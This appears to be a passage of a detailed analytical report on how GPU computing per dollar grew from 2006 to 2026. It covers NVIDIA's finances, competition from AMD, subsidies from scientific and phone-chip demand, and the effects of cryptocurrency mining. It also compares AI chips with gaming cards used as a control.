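The figures below are in millions of dollars. Those up to fiscal 2011 come from NVIDIA's *FY2008 Annual Report on Form 10-K* and *Fiscal Year 2011 Form 10-K*. Most later figures come from its *GPU Business Delivers Across Gaming, Workstation, High-Performance Computing* (2014) and *FY2017 10-K*. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of making the products.

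| Fiscal year | Revenue | Professional graphics and datacenter | Research spending | Research as share of revenue | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 3,069 | 455 | 554 | 18% | 42.4% |
| 2008 | 4,098 | 588 | 692 | 17% | 45.6% |
| 2009 | 3,425 | 693 | 856 | 25% | 34.3% |
| 2010 | 3,326 | 510 | 909 | 27% | 35.4% |
| 2011 | 3,543 | 819 | 849 | 24% | 39.8% |
| 2012 | 3,998 | – | 1,003 | 25% | 51.4% |
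| 2013 | 4,280 | – | 1,147 | 27% | 52.0% |
| 2014 | 4,130 | – | 1,336 | 32% | 54.9% |
| 2015 | 4,682 | 1,112 | 1,360 | 29% | 55.5% |
| 2016 | 5,010 | 1,089 | 1,331 | 27% | 56.1% |
| 2017 | 6,910 | 1,665 | 1,463 | 21% | 58.8% |

The third column has gaps because NVIDIA merged professional cards into its "GPU business" late in fiscal 2013, according to its *NVDA-2013-10K*. A longer series is harder to build because that label covers different products in different years. NVIDIA reported GPU business revenue of $2.52 billion for both fiscal 2008 and fiscal 2011, but the later figure includes chipsets, which connect a PC's processor to its other parts. In fiscal 2008, chipsets were a separate business with sales of $710 million.

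A split by market is available from fiscal 2015:

| Market ($ million) | Fiscal 2015 | Fiscal 2016 | Fiscal 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming | 2,058 | 2,818 | 4,060 |
| Professional graphics | 795 | 750 | 835 |
| Datacenter | 317 | 339 | 830 |
| Automotive | 183 | 320 | 487 |
| PC makers and patent licences | 1,329 | 783 | 698 |

Gaming brought in 44 percent of revenue in fiscal 2015 and 59 percent in fiscal 2017. The nearest equivalent for earlier years is sales of desktop and notebook GPUs, which made up 56 percent of revenue in fiscal 2007, though some of those GPUs went into PCs whose owners didn't play demanding games.

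Over the eleven years, NVIDIA spent about $11.5 billion on research, and its annual budget grew by 10 percent a year. The growth in price-performance therefore depended on a rising research budget, and a projection that assumes a flat budget should probably be lower. It is hard to say by how much, because the budget also covered other products. NVIDIA designed Tegra processors for phones and cars, and in 2011 it bought Icera, a maker of phone modems, for $352 million. It began closing that business in fiscal 2016.

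Some of the money came from a settlement with Intel rather than from chip sales. In January 2011, Intel agreed to pay NVIDIA $1.5 billion over six years to settle a dispute over patents and chipsets. NVIDIA booked $264 million a year from this agreement from fiscal 2015 through 2017, which was equal to 35 percent of its operating income in fiscal 2016.

### How AMD affected prices

AMD entered the graphics market in 2006 by buying ATI, the maker of Radeon cards, for $5.4 billion. Its best-known challenge to NVIDIA's prices came in June 2008 with the Radeon HD 4800 series. NVIDIA had just launched the GTX 280, with a 576 mm² die, at $649. AMD used the same 256 mm² die in the $199 HD 4850 and the $299 HD 4870, which had faster memory and a higher clock speed.

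Within weeks NVIDIA cut the GTX 280's price to $499. This raised the card's FLOP/s per dollar by 30 percent, more than a typical year's progress, without changing the chip. The card's price per mm² of silicon fell from $1.13 to $0.87, close to the HD 4850's $0.78.

The effect is also visible in NVIDIA's gross margin, which fell from 45.6 percent in fiscal 2008 to 34.3 percent in fiscal 2009, though other causes contributed. A charge for replacing chips with faulty packaging caused about half of the fall. Without the charge, the margin would have been 39.8 percent, and some of the remaining fall must be due to the recession. NVIDIA was still blaming "pricing pressures in the marketplace" for lower average prices on mainstream desktop GPUs in fiscal 2010.

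AMD's position weakened later. NVIDIA, citing Mercury Research, put its share of discrete desktop GPUs at 52 percent at the end of 2006 and 64 percent a year later. NVIDIA's *2014 Annual Report* (2014) gives its GPU market share as 65 percent, and NVIDIA said its share of discrete GPUs was approaching 80 percent by 2015. AMD's research budget, which covered CPUs as well as GPUs, fell from $1.45 billion in 2011 to $947 million in 2015. But AMD had another source of graphics income because it designed the chips for both the PlayStation 4 and the Xbox One, the main games consoles of 2013.

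Transistors per dollar in NVIDIA's expensive cards grew by only 13 percent a year after 2010, and part of the slowdown could have come from NVIDIA taking more profit. As its rival weakened, NVIDIA's gross margin rose from about 45 percent in fiscal 2011 to 57 percent in fiscal 2017, excluding the packaging charge and the Intel payments. The cost of making its products therefore fell from 55 to 43 cents per dollar of sales. If NVIDIA had kept the earlier margin and card prices had fallen in proportion, transistors per dollar would have grown by about 19 percent a year.

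That is an upper estimate of the effect, because NVIDIA's chip is only part of the cost of a card and because the company attributed much of its rising margin to selling more high-end products and fewer cheap chips for PC makers. Still, some of the slowdown after 2010 probably had commercial causes.

Annual sales of desktop graphics cards fell from about 65 million in 2013 to about 44 million in 2015, according to Jon Peddie Research, a firm that tracks the market. NVIDIA's gaming revenue still rose by 37 percent between fiscal 2015 and fiscal 2016, as gamers bought more expensive cards. This helped its margins, but the cards with the best FLOP/s per dollar were mostly cheaper models.

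Competition determines how much of each manufacturing saving reaches the buyer, and the baseline comes from a market with two GPU makers, one of which was much weaker by the end of the period.

### What scientific computing bought

NVIDIA entered scientific computing in fiscal 2008 with its Tesla cards and servers. The first Tesla cards used essentially the same chip as the GeForce 8800 and had no FP64 hardware. Del Sozzo and colleagues date NVIDIA's first FP64 hardware to 2008, in the chip that also powered the GTX 280.

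The next design, Fermi, was a larger concession to laboratories. On its Tesla cards in 2010, NVIDIA ran FP64 at half the FP32 rate and added error-correcting memory, which detects and repairs bits that flip by accident. Games can do without this because one wrong pixel doesn't matter, but a single wrong bit can ruin a simulation that runs for weeks. The check bits used for error correction took up an eighth of the card's memory.

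Two supercomputers made these cards famous. China's Tianhe-1A, with 7,168 Tesla GPUs, became the world's fastest in November 2010. Titan, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, took first place two years later with 18,688. Neither brought NVIDIA much revenue by the standards of gaming:

- The workstation version of Tianhe-1A's card had a list price of about $2,500. At that price the whole order comes to $18 million, or 0.5 percent of NVIDIA's revenue in fiscal 2011.
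- At an assumed $3,000 each, Titan's GPUs come to $56 million, or 1.3 percent of revenue in fiscal 2013.

NVIDIA's professional business as a whole was much larger. Its revenue grew by 60 percent in fiscal 2011, to $819 million, and NVIDIA credited both strong Tesla sales and the recovery of corporate spending after the recession. Most of that revenue came from Quadro cards for designers, engineers and film studios.

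US government agencies also paid for research directly. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, awarded a team led by NVIDIA $25 million in 2010 for work on future supercomputers, and in 2012 it added a contract worth up to $20 million for research on energy efficiency. The Department of Energy contributed another $12.4 million in 2012. Together, these awards were worth up to about $57 million, or about 2 percent of what NVIDIA spent on research in fiscal 2011 to 2013. They may have mattered more than their size suggests, because they paid for long-term work on energy use that a company might otherwise postpone.

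Scientific customers seem to have changed the features of GPUs more than the price of FP32 arithmetic. In the short run, the features they wanted may have made gaming cards worse value. The GTX 580 contained FP64 circuits that gamers didn't need, and NVIDIA partly disabled them. In the next generation, NVIDIA split its designs, putting fast FP64 in a large chip for the Titan supercomputer and very little in the smaller chip of the GTX 680. FP32 speed per transistor rose by 74 percent from the GTX 580 to the GTX 680. NVIDIA's new core design explains much of this rise, but leaving out FP64 hardware probably helped.

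Laboratories contributed most by giving NVIDIA a reason to keep GPUs programmable. NVIDIA put the hardware for CUDA into every GeForce card, so gamers paid for most of it, while laboratories supplied the programs and trained programmers. Neural network researchers later used the hardware and built on the laboratories' work.

### Who paid for the process nodes

NVIDIA has no chip factories, and AMD spun off its own into a new company, GlobalFoundries, in 2009. For most of the period, TSMC made both companies' GPUs. It developed each node and spread the cost over all its customers.

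NVIDIA's accounts limit how much of that cost it could have paid. In fiscal 2017 it spent $2.85 billion making its products, a total that includes memory, circuit boards, packaging and testing. TSMC's revenue in 2016 was about $29 billion, so even if all of that money had gone to TSMC, NVIDIA would have supplied less than 10 percent of the foundry's revenue. The same calculation for fiscal 2008 gives at most 23 percent, so GPUs mattered more to TSMC at the start of the period than at the end.

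Phone sales helped pay for chip factories that gamers could not have funded alone. By the middle of the 2010s, more than half of TSMC's revenue came from communications chips, which are mainly for phones. TSMC spent about $10 billion on factories and equipment in 2016, well over NVIDIA's entire revenue.

Phone chips also began moving to new nodes before GPUs. GPUs were among the first chips on 28 nm in 2011, but Apple's phone processors moved to 20 nm in 2014 and GPUs never did. Apple then reached 16 nm about eight months before GPUs. GlobalFoundries made the RX 480, the best-value card in the table of twelve, on a 14 nm process licensed from Samsung, which had already used the process for its own phone chips.

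PC buyers also contributed, though less directly. Intel developed nodes for its own factories, but Intel and the makers of memory chips bought lithography machines (which print the circuit patterns) from the same few suppliers as TSMC. Orders from Intel and the memory makers helped pay to develop machines that were later used to make GPUs.

The baseline therefore includes a subsidy from other chip buyers, who shared a fixed cost that GPU buyers would otherwise have had to pay, though no one sold GPUs below cost. The historical growth of 25 percent a year needed both a gaming market of a few billion dollars a year and a much larger market for phones and PCs, so it doesn't show that gaming revenue alone can sustain that rate.

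### How much AI was in the market

Researchers trained neural networks on gaming cards almost from the start. In 2009 Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng at Stanford used a GTX 280 to train networks with up to 100 million adjustable parameters. The card was up to 70 times as fast as a dual-core processor, and it cut the largest jobs from several weeks to about a day.

The result that persuaded most of the field came in 2012. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained AlexNet, a network that recognizes objects in photographs, on 1.2 million images. The network was too large for the 3 GB of memory on one GTX 580 card, so they split it across two and trained it for five to six days. In that year's ImageNet competition, AlexNet's five best guesses missed the correct label for 15.3 percent of images, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up.

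These experiments made AI researchers aware of GPUs, but they required very few cards and no AI-specific chips. NVIDIA responded in stages. In 2014 it released cuDNN, a library of fast routines for neural networks. The library made existing cards more useful for AI without changing their peak speed or price, so it does not directly affect a series of FLOP/s per dollar.

Del Sozzo and colleagues note that programs could use 16-bit precision only through software emulation until the P100 added FP16 hardware in 2016. The P100 also had stacked memory, which places layers of memory chips beside the GPU to move data faster. Stacked memory is weaker evidence of AI's influence than the FP16 hardware, because AMD had already sold it to gamers in the Radeon R9 Fury X in 2015.

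NVIDIA promoted deep learning well before it earned much from it. In February 2016, it advertised "sharply growing customer engagements in deep learning" in a headline of its annual results (NVIDIA, 2016). Datacenter revenue had risen by only $22 million over the year reported, to a total of $339 million, which was 12 percent of gaming revenue. NVIDIA later credited the increase to demand for deep learning and other computing from hyperscale companies, which operate the largest datacenters.

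Even $339 million overstates AI sales in datacenters, since it includes cards for scientific simulation and for running office desktops remotely. But it leaves out gaming cards that people bought for AI, which nobody counted. AI researchers probably bought fewer than 100,000 of these in fiscal 2016. At $1,000 each, 100,000 cards would have brought NVIDIA at most $100 million, or 3.5 percent of its gaming revenue, and made up 0.2 percent of the desktop cards sold in 2015. That $100 million plus all datacenter sales would be less than 9 percent of the company's revenue.

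This changed during 2016. The table combines figures from NVIDIA's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2017 Results* and TOP500's *NVIDIA Reports Strong First Quarter on Record Datacenter Revenue*. The May–July figure is the annual total minus the other three quarters.

| Quarter | Datacenter revenue ($ million) | Share of NVIDIA's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Nov 2015 – Jan 2016 | 97 | 6.9% |
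| Feb – Apr 2016 | 143 | 11.0% |
| May – Jul 2016 | 151 | 10.6% |
| Aug – Oct 2016 | 240 | 12.0% |
| Nov 2016 – Jan 2017 | 296 | 13.6% |
| Feb – Apr 2017 | 409 | 21.1% |

AI could have influenced GPUs through the research budget before it showed up in sales. But in fiscal 2015, NVIDIA's entire datacenter revenue, before production costs, equalled only 23 percent of its research spending. On balance, gamers were subsidizing AI hardware. If this diverted engineers from gaming, price-performance up to 2016 may have grown slightly more slowly than it would have without AI.

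### Cryptocurrency mining

Cryptocurrency mining is a second source of contamination, and it mainly affects street prices. Miners earn coins by repeating a calculation many times, and for some coins GPUs are the best hardware.

Bitcoin miners moved from GPUs to specially built chips around 2013. Litecoin, a rival currency, used a calculation that needs more memory, and specialized chips for it arrived later. Radeon cards mined more Litecoin per dollar than NVIDIA's, and in the winter of 2013–14 miners in the United States bought so many that shops ran short. The Radeon R9 290, launched at $399, often sold for $500 or more. At $500 it delivered 9.7 billion FLOP/s per dollar, 20 percent less than the 12.2 billion at its launch price.

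By the end of 2014, after miners had sold off their used cards and NVIDIA had launched the GTX 970, a new R9 290 cost less than $300, which raised its FLOP/s per dollar to more than 16 billion. A trend fitted to that one year of street prices would show an improvement of about two thirds, even though the hardware hadn't changed.

The boom distorted the slopes of longer series much less. The slope formula weights each observation in proportion to its distance from the middle of the period, *t* − *t̄*. AI Impacts fitted its pre-2017 street prices from March 2011 to December 2016, a period whose midpoint is the beginning of 2014. A temporary price rise there lowers the whole line a little but hardly tilts it. The 2017 boom distorts the slope more in a series that ends soon afterwards, because it raises prices near one end.

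Launch prices avoid most of this problem because makers set them before the shortages. But a maker that expects miners to buy its next card can still set a higher launch price.

Sales labelled "gaming" can include cards bought for mining. In 2022 NVIDIA paid $5.5 million to settle charges by the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it had failed to tell investors how much miners contributed to its gaming revenue in fiscal 2018. The label describes the type of card, and the company can't always know who bought it. Gaming sales can also include cards used for AI, so the estimate above allows for those separately.

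### Choose the last year

There are reasonable arguments for ending the baseline in 2012, when AlexNet showed what GPUs could do, or in 2014, when NVIDIA released cuDNN. Either choice excludes more AI influence, but it also shortens the series. Refitting the table of twelve cards with different end dates shows the cost:

| Last card included | Number of cards | Annual growth | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
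| GTX 680, March 2012 | 7 | 48% | 1–117% |
| GTX 970, September 2014 | 9 | 40% | 15–71% |
| GTX 980 Ti, June 2015 | 10 | 34% | 14–59% |
| RX 480, June 2016 | 12 | 34% | 19–51% |

With the 2012 cut-off, the interval is too wide for the estimate to be useful. Growth is higher in the first two rows largely because the 8800 GTX's low value has more influence in a shorter series, so the difference does not prove that AI slowed progress. Still, adding the later cards does not raise the estimate, as it would if AI had given gaming cards a large boost. The frontier is more sensitive to the final cards because the RX 480 sets its last record.

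The end of 2016 is the best cut-off for launch-price data on gaming cards. The GTX 1080 and the RX 480 went on sale in May and June of that year, when datacenter customers still supplied only about a tenth of NVIDIA's revenue. A new GPU takes several years to design, so engineers made the main decisions about both cards when that share was even lower. By the spring of 2017, the share had doubled and miners were buying up shops' stock, so the buyers and prices were both unlike those of the previous ten years. Datacenter cards need an earlier cut-off that excludes the P100, even though it falls within the 2006–2016 period.

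## Check the baseline against GPUs sold since 2016

The 2006–2016 record suggests that computing per dollar grows 20 to 30 percent a year after inflation. GPUs sold since then can be used to check that range. AI chips show how fast computing per dollar improved once AI companies were paying for it. Gaming cards, measured in the same ordinary FP32 arithmetic as the earlier GPUs, give a rough idea of how fast it would have improved without demand from those companies.

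### Datacenter GPUs from 2007 to 2025

Del Sozzo and colleagues collected the specifications of 102 datacenter GPUs that NVIDIA released from 2007 to 2025 and fitted an exponential trend to each measure. They found release prices for only 68, so the growth rates per dollar are based on those.

| Measure, per dollar | Annual growth | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 40.8% | 2.0 |
| FP16 with sparsity | 49.7% | 1.7 |
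| FP32 | 31.3% | 2.5 |
| FP32 with sparsity | 39.6% | 2.1 |
| Memory size | 9.0% | 8.0 |
| Memory bandwidth | 7.8% | 9.2 |

Sparsity is a hardware feature, available since 2020, that doubles peak speed if at least two of every four numbers in a matrix are zero. Few programs outside AI meet that condition. The rate for memory bandwidth is 5.6 percent for the best GPU of each year and 4.6 percent for GPUs without stacked memory, so the full range is about 5 to 8 percent.

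The first two FP16 rows each combine speeds from different kinds of circuit. NVIDIA's datacenter GPUs had no FP16 hardware before 2016, so for those years the study uses each card's FP32 speed. From 2017 it uses the speed of the tensor cores. This fairly describes what a buyer of AI computing could get, since someone training a network in 2012 had to use FP32 hardware. But it means the trend includes a change of number format and a change of circuit as well as ordinary progress.

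The FP32 rows include TF32 speeds from 2020 on, so the 31.3 percent isn't comparable with the 2006–2016 range either. The fastest GPU in the data reaches 2,250 trillion FLOP/s in FP16 and 1,125 trillion in "FP32", and both figures come from tensor cores.

A comparison with Epoch AI's earlier work shows how much the pooling matters. Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, found that FP16 speed per chip grew by 36 percent a year, against 62 percent in the newer study. Del Sozzo and colleagues report that Epoch AI's rate per dollar was 30 percent for both FP16 and FP32. They attribute the difference from their own results to Epoch AI's sample of about 170 devices from many makers and its separate series for tensor cores. They prefer to pool tensor cores with ordinary cores because the two compete for space on the same chip.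 Separate series suit a baseline without AI better, and they bring growth in FP16 per dollar back down to about the pre-2016 rate.

The study does not adjust its prices for inflation. US consumer prices rose by about 2.5 percent a year over the period, and adjusting for this raises the main rates of price-performance growth to roughly 44 percent a year for FP16 and 35 percent for FP32. The recorded prices rose by 14.8 percent a year, which offset much of the growth in speed.

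### What AI companies got for their money

In 2026 Epoch AI estimated the performance per dollar of the AI chips bought in each quarter from 2023 to 2025. It found that this grew 49 percent a year after adjusting for inflation (90 percent interval 36 to 66 percent), or 45 percent without the adjustment. The analysis covers 24 chips from NVIDIA, AMD, Google, Amazon and two Chinese makers.

The performance measure is the peak number of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the format. The P100 performs 10.6 trillion operations per second in FP32 or 21.2 trillion in FP16, and both work out to 339 trillion bit-operations per second. Doubling the speed by halving the bits therefore leaves the measure unchanged. Tensor cores still raise it, since the V100's reach 125 × 16 = 2,000 trillion bit-operations per second, about four times as many as its ordinary FP32 cores.

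The adjustment also doesn't remove all of the benefit of short formats if a chipmaker gives one of them extra hardware. Del Sozzo and colleagues list NVIDIA's B300 at 14,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second and 4,500 trillion 8-bit ones, a ratio of 3.1 instead of the usual 2. After the adjustment, the chip therefore scores 56 percent higher when measured in 4-bit operations than in 8-bit ones.

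Epoch AI then weights each chip by sales:

**performance per dollar = Σ (performance × units sold) ÷ Σ (price × units sold)**

The average can rise without any chip becoming faster or cheaper, because buyers switch to a better one. Most of the growth came from such a switch. The quarterly figures more than doubled between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025, as NVIDIA's Blackwell chips replaced the older Hopper generation, and changed much less before and after. The twelve quarters of data mostly reflect this one change of generation, so they are a weak basis for a long-run rate. The first and last quarters alone give growth of about 40 percent a year.

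A longer comparison in the same analysis is more reassuring. The GB300, a Blackwell chip from 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, adjusted for inflation, and delivers roughly 200 times the performance. It is therefore about 37 times as cost-effective, which is again an improvement of 49 percent a year over nine years.

Subtracting 25 percent from 49 percent would not isolate the effect of AI. The 49 percent figure includes matrix circuits, which an FP32 series leaves out, and it is based on purchases, while the older series is based on launches. It also counts NVIDIA's chips at their sale price, which includes a high profit margin, but Google's and Amazon's at roughly what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners. A shift in spending towards Google's chips would therefore look like technical progress even if it only avoided NVIDIA's margin.

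### What made a single chip a thousand times faster

NVIDIA has published its own breakdown of the AI-era gain. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023), a talk by the company's chief scientist, compares the speed of inference, or running a trained model, on the K20X of 2012 (3.94 trillion operations per second) and the H100 (4,000 trillion). *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) extends the comparison to the B200 (20,000 trillion). The shares below are logarithmic, as in the earlier breakdown of gaming cards.

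| Source of the gain | To the H100 | Share | To the B200 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | × 16 | 40% | × 32 | 41% |
| Complex instructions, mainly matrix ones | × 12.5 | 37% | × 12.5 | 30% |
| Process nodes | × 2.5 | 13% | × 3 | 13% |
| Sparsity | × 2 | 10% | × 2 | 8% |
| Larger die | – | – | × 2 | 8% |
| Product | × 1,000 | 100% | × 4,800 | 100% |

Moving from 32 bits to 8 gives more than a fourfold gain because a multiplier's size grows faster than the number of bits. In Dally's figures for a 45 nm process, a 32-bit floating-point multiplier occupies 7,700 square micrometres and uses 3.7 picojoules per multiplication. An 8-bit integer multiplier occupies 282 square micrometres and uses 0.2 picojoules.

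Matrix instructions save energy by doing more arithmetic per instruction. Fetching and decoding an instruction and collecting its inputs uses about 30 picojoules, however much arithmetic follows. A single FP16 multiply-add uses 1.5 picojoules, so the overhead is twenty times the energy used for the arithmetic. A matrix instruction uses 110 picojoules for arithmetic, with about the same overhead.

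Short formats, matrix instructions and sparsity all depended on AI, because neural networks tolerate rough numbers, consist mostly of matrix multiplication and keep working when many of their values are set to zero. Games and most simulations have at most one of these properties. *Heeding Huang's Law*, an article by Merritt on NVIDIA's blog, also reports Dally's view that the growth of language models had been "setting the pace" for hardware makers. Together the three techniques account for a factor of 400 in the 1,000-fold gain. A high chip specialization return would capture this kind of gain, and graphics produced little of it.

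The remaining 2.5 is not an estimate of progress without AI, although it is tempting to read it that way. It would mean growth of just under 10 percent a year. Specification sheets give a very different split. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), the H100 runs FP16 on its tensor cores at 990 trillion FLOP/s, about 15 times its ordinary FP32 speed. The ordinary speed is therefore about 66 trillion, or 17 times the K20X's. The thousandfold gain can then be written as:

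17 (ordinary FP32) × 15 (FP16 on tensor cores) × 2 (8-bit numbers) × 2 (sparsity) = 1,020

Ordinary arithmetic now accounts for 41 percent of the gain instead of 13 percent. Part of the difference must come from power, which isn't in Dally's list. His 2024 slides show speed rising 5,000-fold but efficiency only 1,250-fold, so the chips drew about four times as much power. His factors explain an AI chip's speed at AI tasks, but they can't be used to work out how fast the same company's chips improved at other tasks.

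These figures also don't measure performance per dollar. The B200 doubles die size by joining two of the largest dies a factory can print, and customers pay for both.

In 2024, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, presented another thousandfold claim, this one covering eight years instead of ten. As Del Sozzo and colleagues point out, it compares the P100's 19 trillion FP16 operations per second with the B200's 20,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second with sparsity. The claim implies growth of 138 percent a year, which can't continue through further cuts in precision because there are few bits left to remove.

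### Gaming cards as a control

A control series should be affected by AI as little as possible, so datacenter GPUs are unsuitable, even if only their ordinary FP32 cores are counted. People don't buy an H100 for its ordinary FP32 arithmetic. At the $30,000 that Epoch AI uses for 2023, it delivers 2.2 billion ordinary FP32 FLOP/s per dollar, while the GTX 1080 Ti, a gaming card, delivered 16 billion in 2017.

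The table lists NVIDIA gaming cards that cost $700 to $800 at launch. As before, speeds are based on the boost clock, and prices are US launch prices for the cheapest version.

| Card | Launch | Price ($) | Peak FP32 (billion FLOP/s) | Billion FLOP/s per $ | Million transistors per $ | Memory bandwidth (MB/s) per $ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTX 1080 Ti | Mar 2017 | 699 | 11,340 | 16.2 | 17.2 | 692 |
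| RTX 2080 | Sep 2018 | 699 | 10,068 | 14.4 | 19.5 | 641 |
| RTX 3080 | Sep 2020 | 699 | 29,768 | 42.6 | 40.5 | 1,087 |
| RTX 4070 Ti | Jan 2023 | 799 | 40,090 | 50.2 | 44.8 | 631 |
| RTX 4070 Ti Super | Jan 2024 | 799 | 44,099 | 55.2 | 57.4 | 841 |
| RTX 5070 Ti | Feb 2025 | 749 | 43,904 | 58.6 | 60.9 | 1,196 |

From the first card to the last, FLOP/s per dollar rose by a factor of 3.6 in 7.95 years:

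annual growth = 3.61^(1/7.95) − 1 = 17.5 percent

US consumer prices rose by about 31 percent over the same years. In constant dollars, price-performance grew by a factor of 4.7, or 22 percent a year, which is a doubling time of 3.5 years. This growth rate is within the 2006–2016 range but near the bottom.

The estimate is between 16 and 18 percent before inflation whether the last card is the $999 RTX 5080, the $1,999 RTX 5090 or the $299 RTX 5060. A regression on the six cards gives 21 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 9 to 34 percent. The regression estimate is higher than the endpoint estimate mainly because the poor value of the RTX 2080 pulls down the early part of the line.

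The choice of the first card matters more. The best value in 2016 was AMD's RX 480, at 29.3 billion FLOP/s per dollar, nearly twice the GTX 1080 Ti's figure. From the RX 480 to the RTX 5060, at 64.2 billion, growth is only 9 percent a year, or 13 percent after inflation. AMD's RX 9070 XT, released in March 2025 at $599, has a theoretical peak of 81 billion per dollar, but it can exceed half of that only when the compiler finds pairs of instructions to run together. Counting the full peak gives growth of 16 percent a year after inflation. Either way, the best-value cards improved more slowly than in 2006–2016, when the strict frontier grew by about 20 percent a year.

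A much broader sample gives a higher figure. Baily and colleagues, whose work Del Sozzo and colleagues discuss, used a database of NVIDIA and AMD cards of every class and counted mainly ordinary cores. They report that speed rose by 23 percent a year and prices fell by 1 percent, so FLOP/s per dollar grew by 24 percent a year. They also report that the cost of computing fell by about 24 percent a year, but that would mean growth of 32 percent. The 24 percent is probably the sum of the two rates, misread as a fall in cost. Their sample includes datacenter cards, so it is a less clean control than the table.

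There is no newer generation to add, because the RTX 50 series was still NVIDIA's current gaming generation in November 2026, when TechRadar's *Nvidia RTX 5080 Super rumor suggests it's now delayed* reported that the RTX 5080 Super, an updated card in that series, had probably been delayed.

### Design changes inside the control

Nearly all of the growth in the table came between the RTX 2080 and the RTX 3080, when FLOP/s per dollar almost tripled. It had fallen by 11 percent from the GTX 1080 Ti to the RTX 2080, and it rose by only 7 or 8 percent a year from the RTX 3080 to the RTX 5070 Ti.

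Part of that step comes from how cores are counted. In the GTX 1080 Ti, each group of 128 cores handles both floating-point and integer instructions. In 2018 NVIDIA changed the group to 64 floating-point cores and 64 separate integer cores, and the peak formula doesn't count the integer ones. In 2020 it made the integer cores able to run FP32 instructions too, which doubled the number of counted cores back to 128.

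The benefit of that doubling depends on the program. NVIDIA said of its 2018 design that typical programs contain about 36 integer instructions for every 100 floating-point ones. In the 2018 layout, the 100 floating-point instructions determine the running time. In the 2020 layout, all 136 instructions share twice as many cores, so they take as long as 68 did before. The speedup is therefore 100/68, or 1.47, although the peak has doubled.

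A series that starts with the RTX 20 cards will therefore show far too much growth. One that starts with the GTX 1080 Ti mostly avoids this error, since its cores also had to split their time between floating-point and integer work. Some error remains because reviewers generally found the RTX 3080 about 1.7 times as fast as the RTX 2080 in games at 4K, while its peak is 3.0 times as high. The RTX 2080 was roughly as fast as the GTX 1080 Ti, so 1.7 can also replace the peak ratio for 2017 to 2020. This lowers growth over the whole period to about 11 percent a year, or 15 percent after inflation.

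The rest of the 2020 step came from cheaper silicon. NVIDIA had Samsung make the RTX 30 series on an 8 nm process, and transistors per dollar doubled. TSMC made the cards before and after.

NVIDIA also used part of the control cards' chips for AI hardware. The RTX 2080 has 13 percent more transistors than the GTX 1080 Ti but a lower FP32 peak, because NVIDIA used space for tensor cores, circuits for ray tracing (a way of simulating light) and separate integer cores. This helps explain the flat stretch that AI Impacts found between 2017 and early 2020. Over the whole table, clock speeds rose by 55 percent but FP32 speed per transistor hardly changed, so operations per cycle per transistor fell by about a third.

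Tensor cores are only one of the causes, since larger caches and ray tracing also used transistors. Gamers do benefit from tensor cores, which NVIDIA uses to run neural networks that enlarge images and insert extra frames. But the ordinary FP32 series includes the cost of tensor cores and none of their benefit. Without AI, some of the chip area they take up would probably have gone to ordinary cores.

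### AI's effect on the price of gaming cards

NVIDIA's gross margin rose from 59 percent in fiscal 2017 to about 75 percent in fiscal 2025. The company doesn't publish a separate margin for gaming cards, but if that margin rose as much, production costs fell from 41 to 25 cents per dollar of gaming sales. At the old margin, the RTX 5070 Ti would then have offered up to 1.65 times as much computing per dollar, and computing per dollar would have grown 25 percent a year since 2017 instead of 17.5 percent, before adjusting for inflation. The true effect is surely smaller, because datacenter sales made up most of NVIDIA's revenue by 2025 and earned most of the extra profit.

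AI orders also compete with gaming cards for parts. TSMC makes the RTX 40 and RTX 50 series on a process closely related to the one it uses for NVIDIA's datacenter GPUs of the same years. The competition is more visible in memory. The few companies that make graphics memory also make the stacked memory for AI chips, and Del Sozzo and colleagues cite a December 2025 Reuters report that the AI boom has caused a shortage of memory chips.

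Card prices were already above list when the RTX 50 series launched, and they climbed through 2026. *GPU prices keep surging in 2026* (Bendle, 2026) attributed the increases to more expensive video memory and a lack of discounts in August, and *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* (Hively, 2026) linked them to tight memory supplies in November. *GeForce RTX 50 GPUs Tipped For Big Price Hikes This Month* (Leong, 2026) reported that NVIDIA was expected to follow AMD with increases of up to $500 over list prices.

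TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) has the best data. It records the cheapest card in stock in each of ten countries, and these prices rose 35 percent in three months. In October 2026, the RTX 5050 cost at least $420 in the United States, 69 percent above its launch price of $249. That is an extreme case, since the average across the ten countries was 41 percent above list.

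At $420, the RTX 5050 delivers 31 billion FLOP/s per dollar, barely more than the RX 480 did at launch ten years earlier. In mid-November, one large US retailer was selling the RTX 5090 for about three times its list price. At that price it delivers 17.5 billion FLOP/s per dollar, close to what the GTX 1080 Ti delivered in 2017.

A street-price series that ends in late 2026 would thus show little or no progress in a decade, but that result would reflect the memory shortage far more than how chips improve without AI. If the RTX 5070 Ti had also risen 41 percent above list by October 2026, the control's growth before inflation would drop from 17.5 to about 10 percent a year. Ending the control with the launch prices of early 2025 is better, because makers set them before the worst of the shortage.

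### Work out the gap

A comparison between AI chips and the control should cover the same years and adjust for inflation. Epoch AI's pair from 2016 and 2025 is the best match because it is already adjusted for inflation and covers nearly the same period as the gaming cards.

| | Annual growth after inflation | Multiple over nine years |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips, P100 to GB300 | 49% | 37 |
| Gaming cards, GTX 1080 Ti to RTX 5070 Ti | 22% | 5.8 |
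| Ratio | 23% | 6.4 |

Growth rates compound, so the gap is the ratio 1.49 / 1.22, or 23 percent a year. By this measure, a dollar in 2025 bought about six times as much AI computing as it would have if AI computing per dollar had improved only as fast as it did for gaming cards.

The sixfold gap is the net result of a large gain for AI buyers from specialized circuits and a smaller loss from higher prices and chips with less room for ordinary cores. At its 2025 price, an H100 is 16 times as cost-effective as a P100 (37 divided by the GB300's advantage of 2.33 over the H100). Its tensor cores account for a factor of 7.5 after adjusting for bits. The remaining factor of 2.1 is the improvement in ordinary FP32 arithmetic over nine years, or 9 percent a year, compared with 22 percent for the gaming cards.

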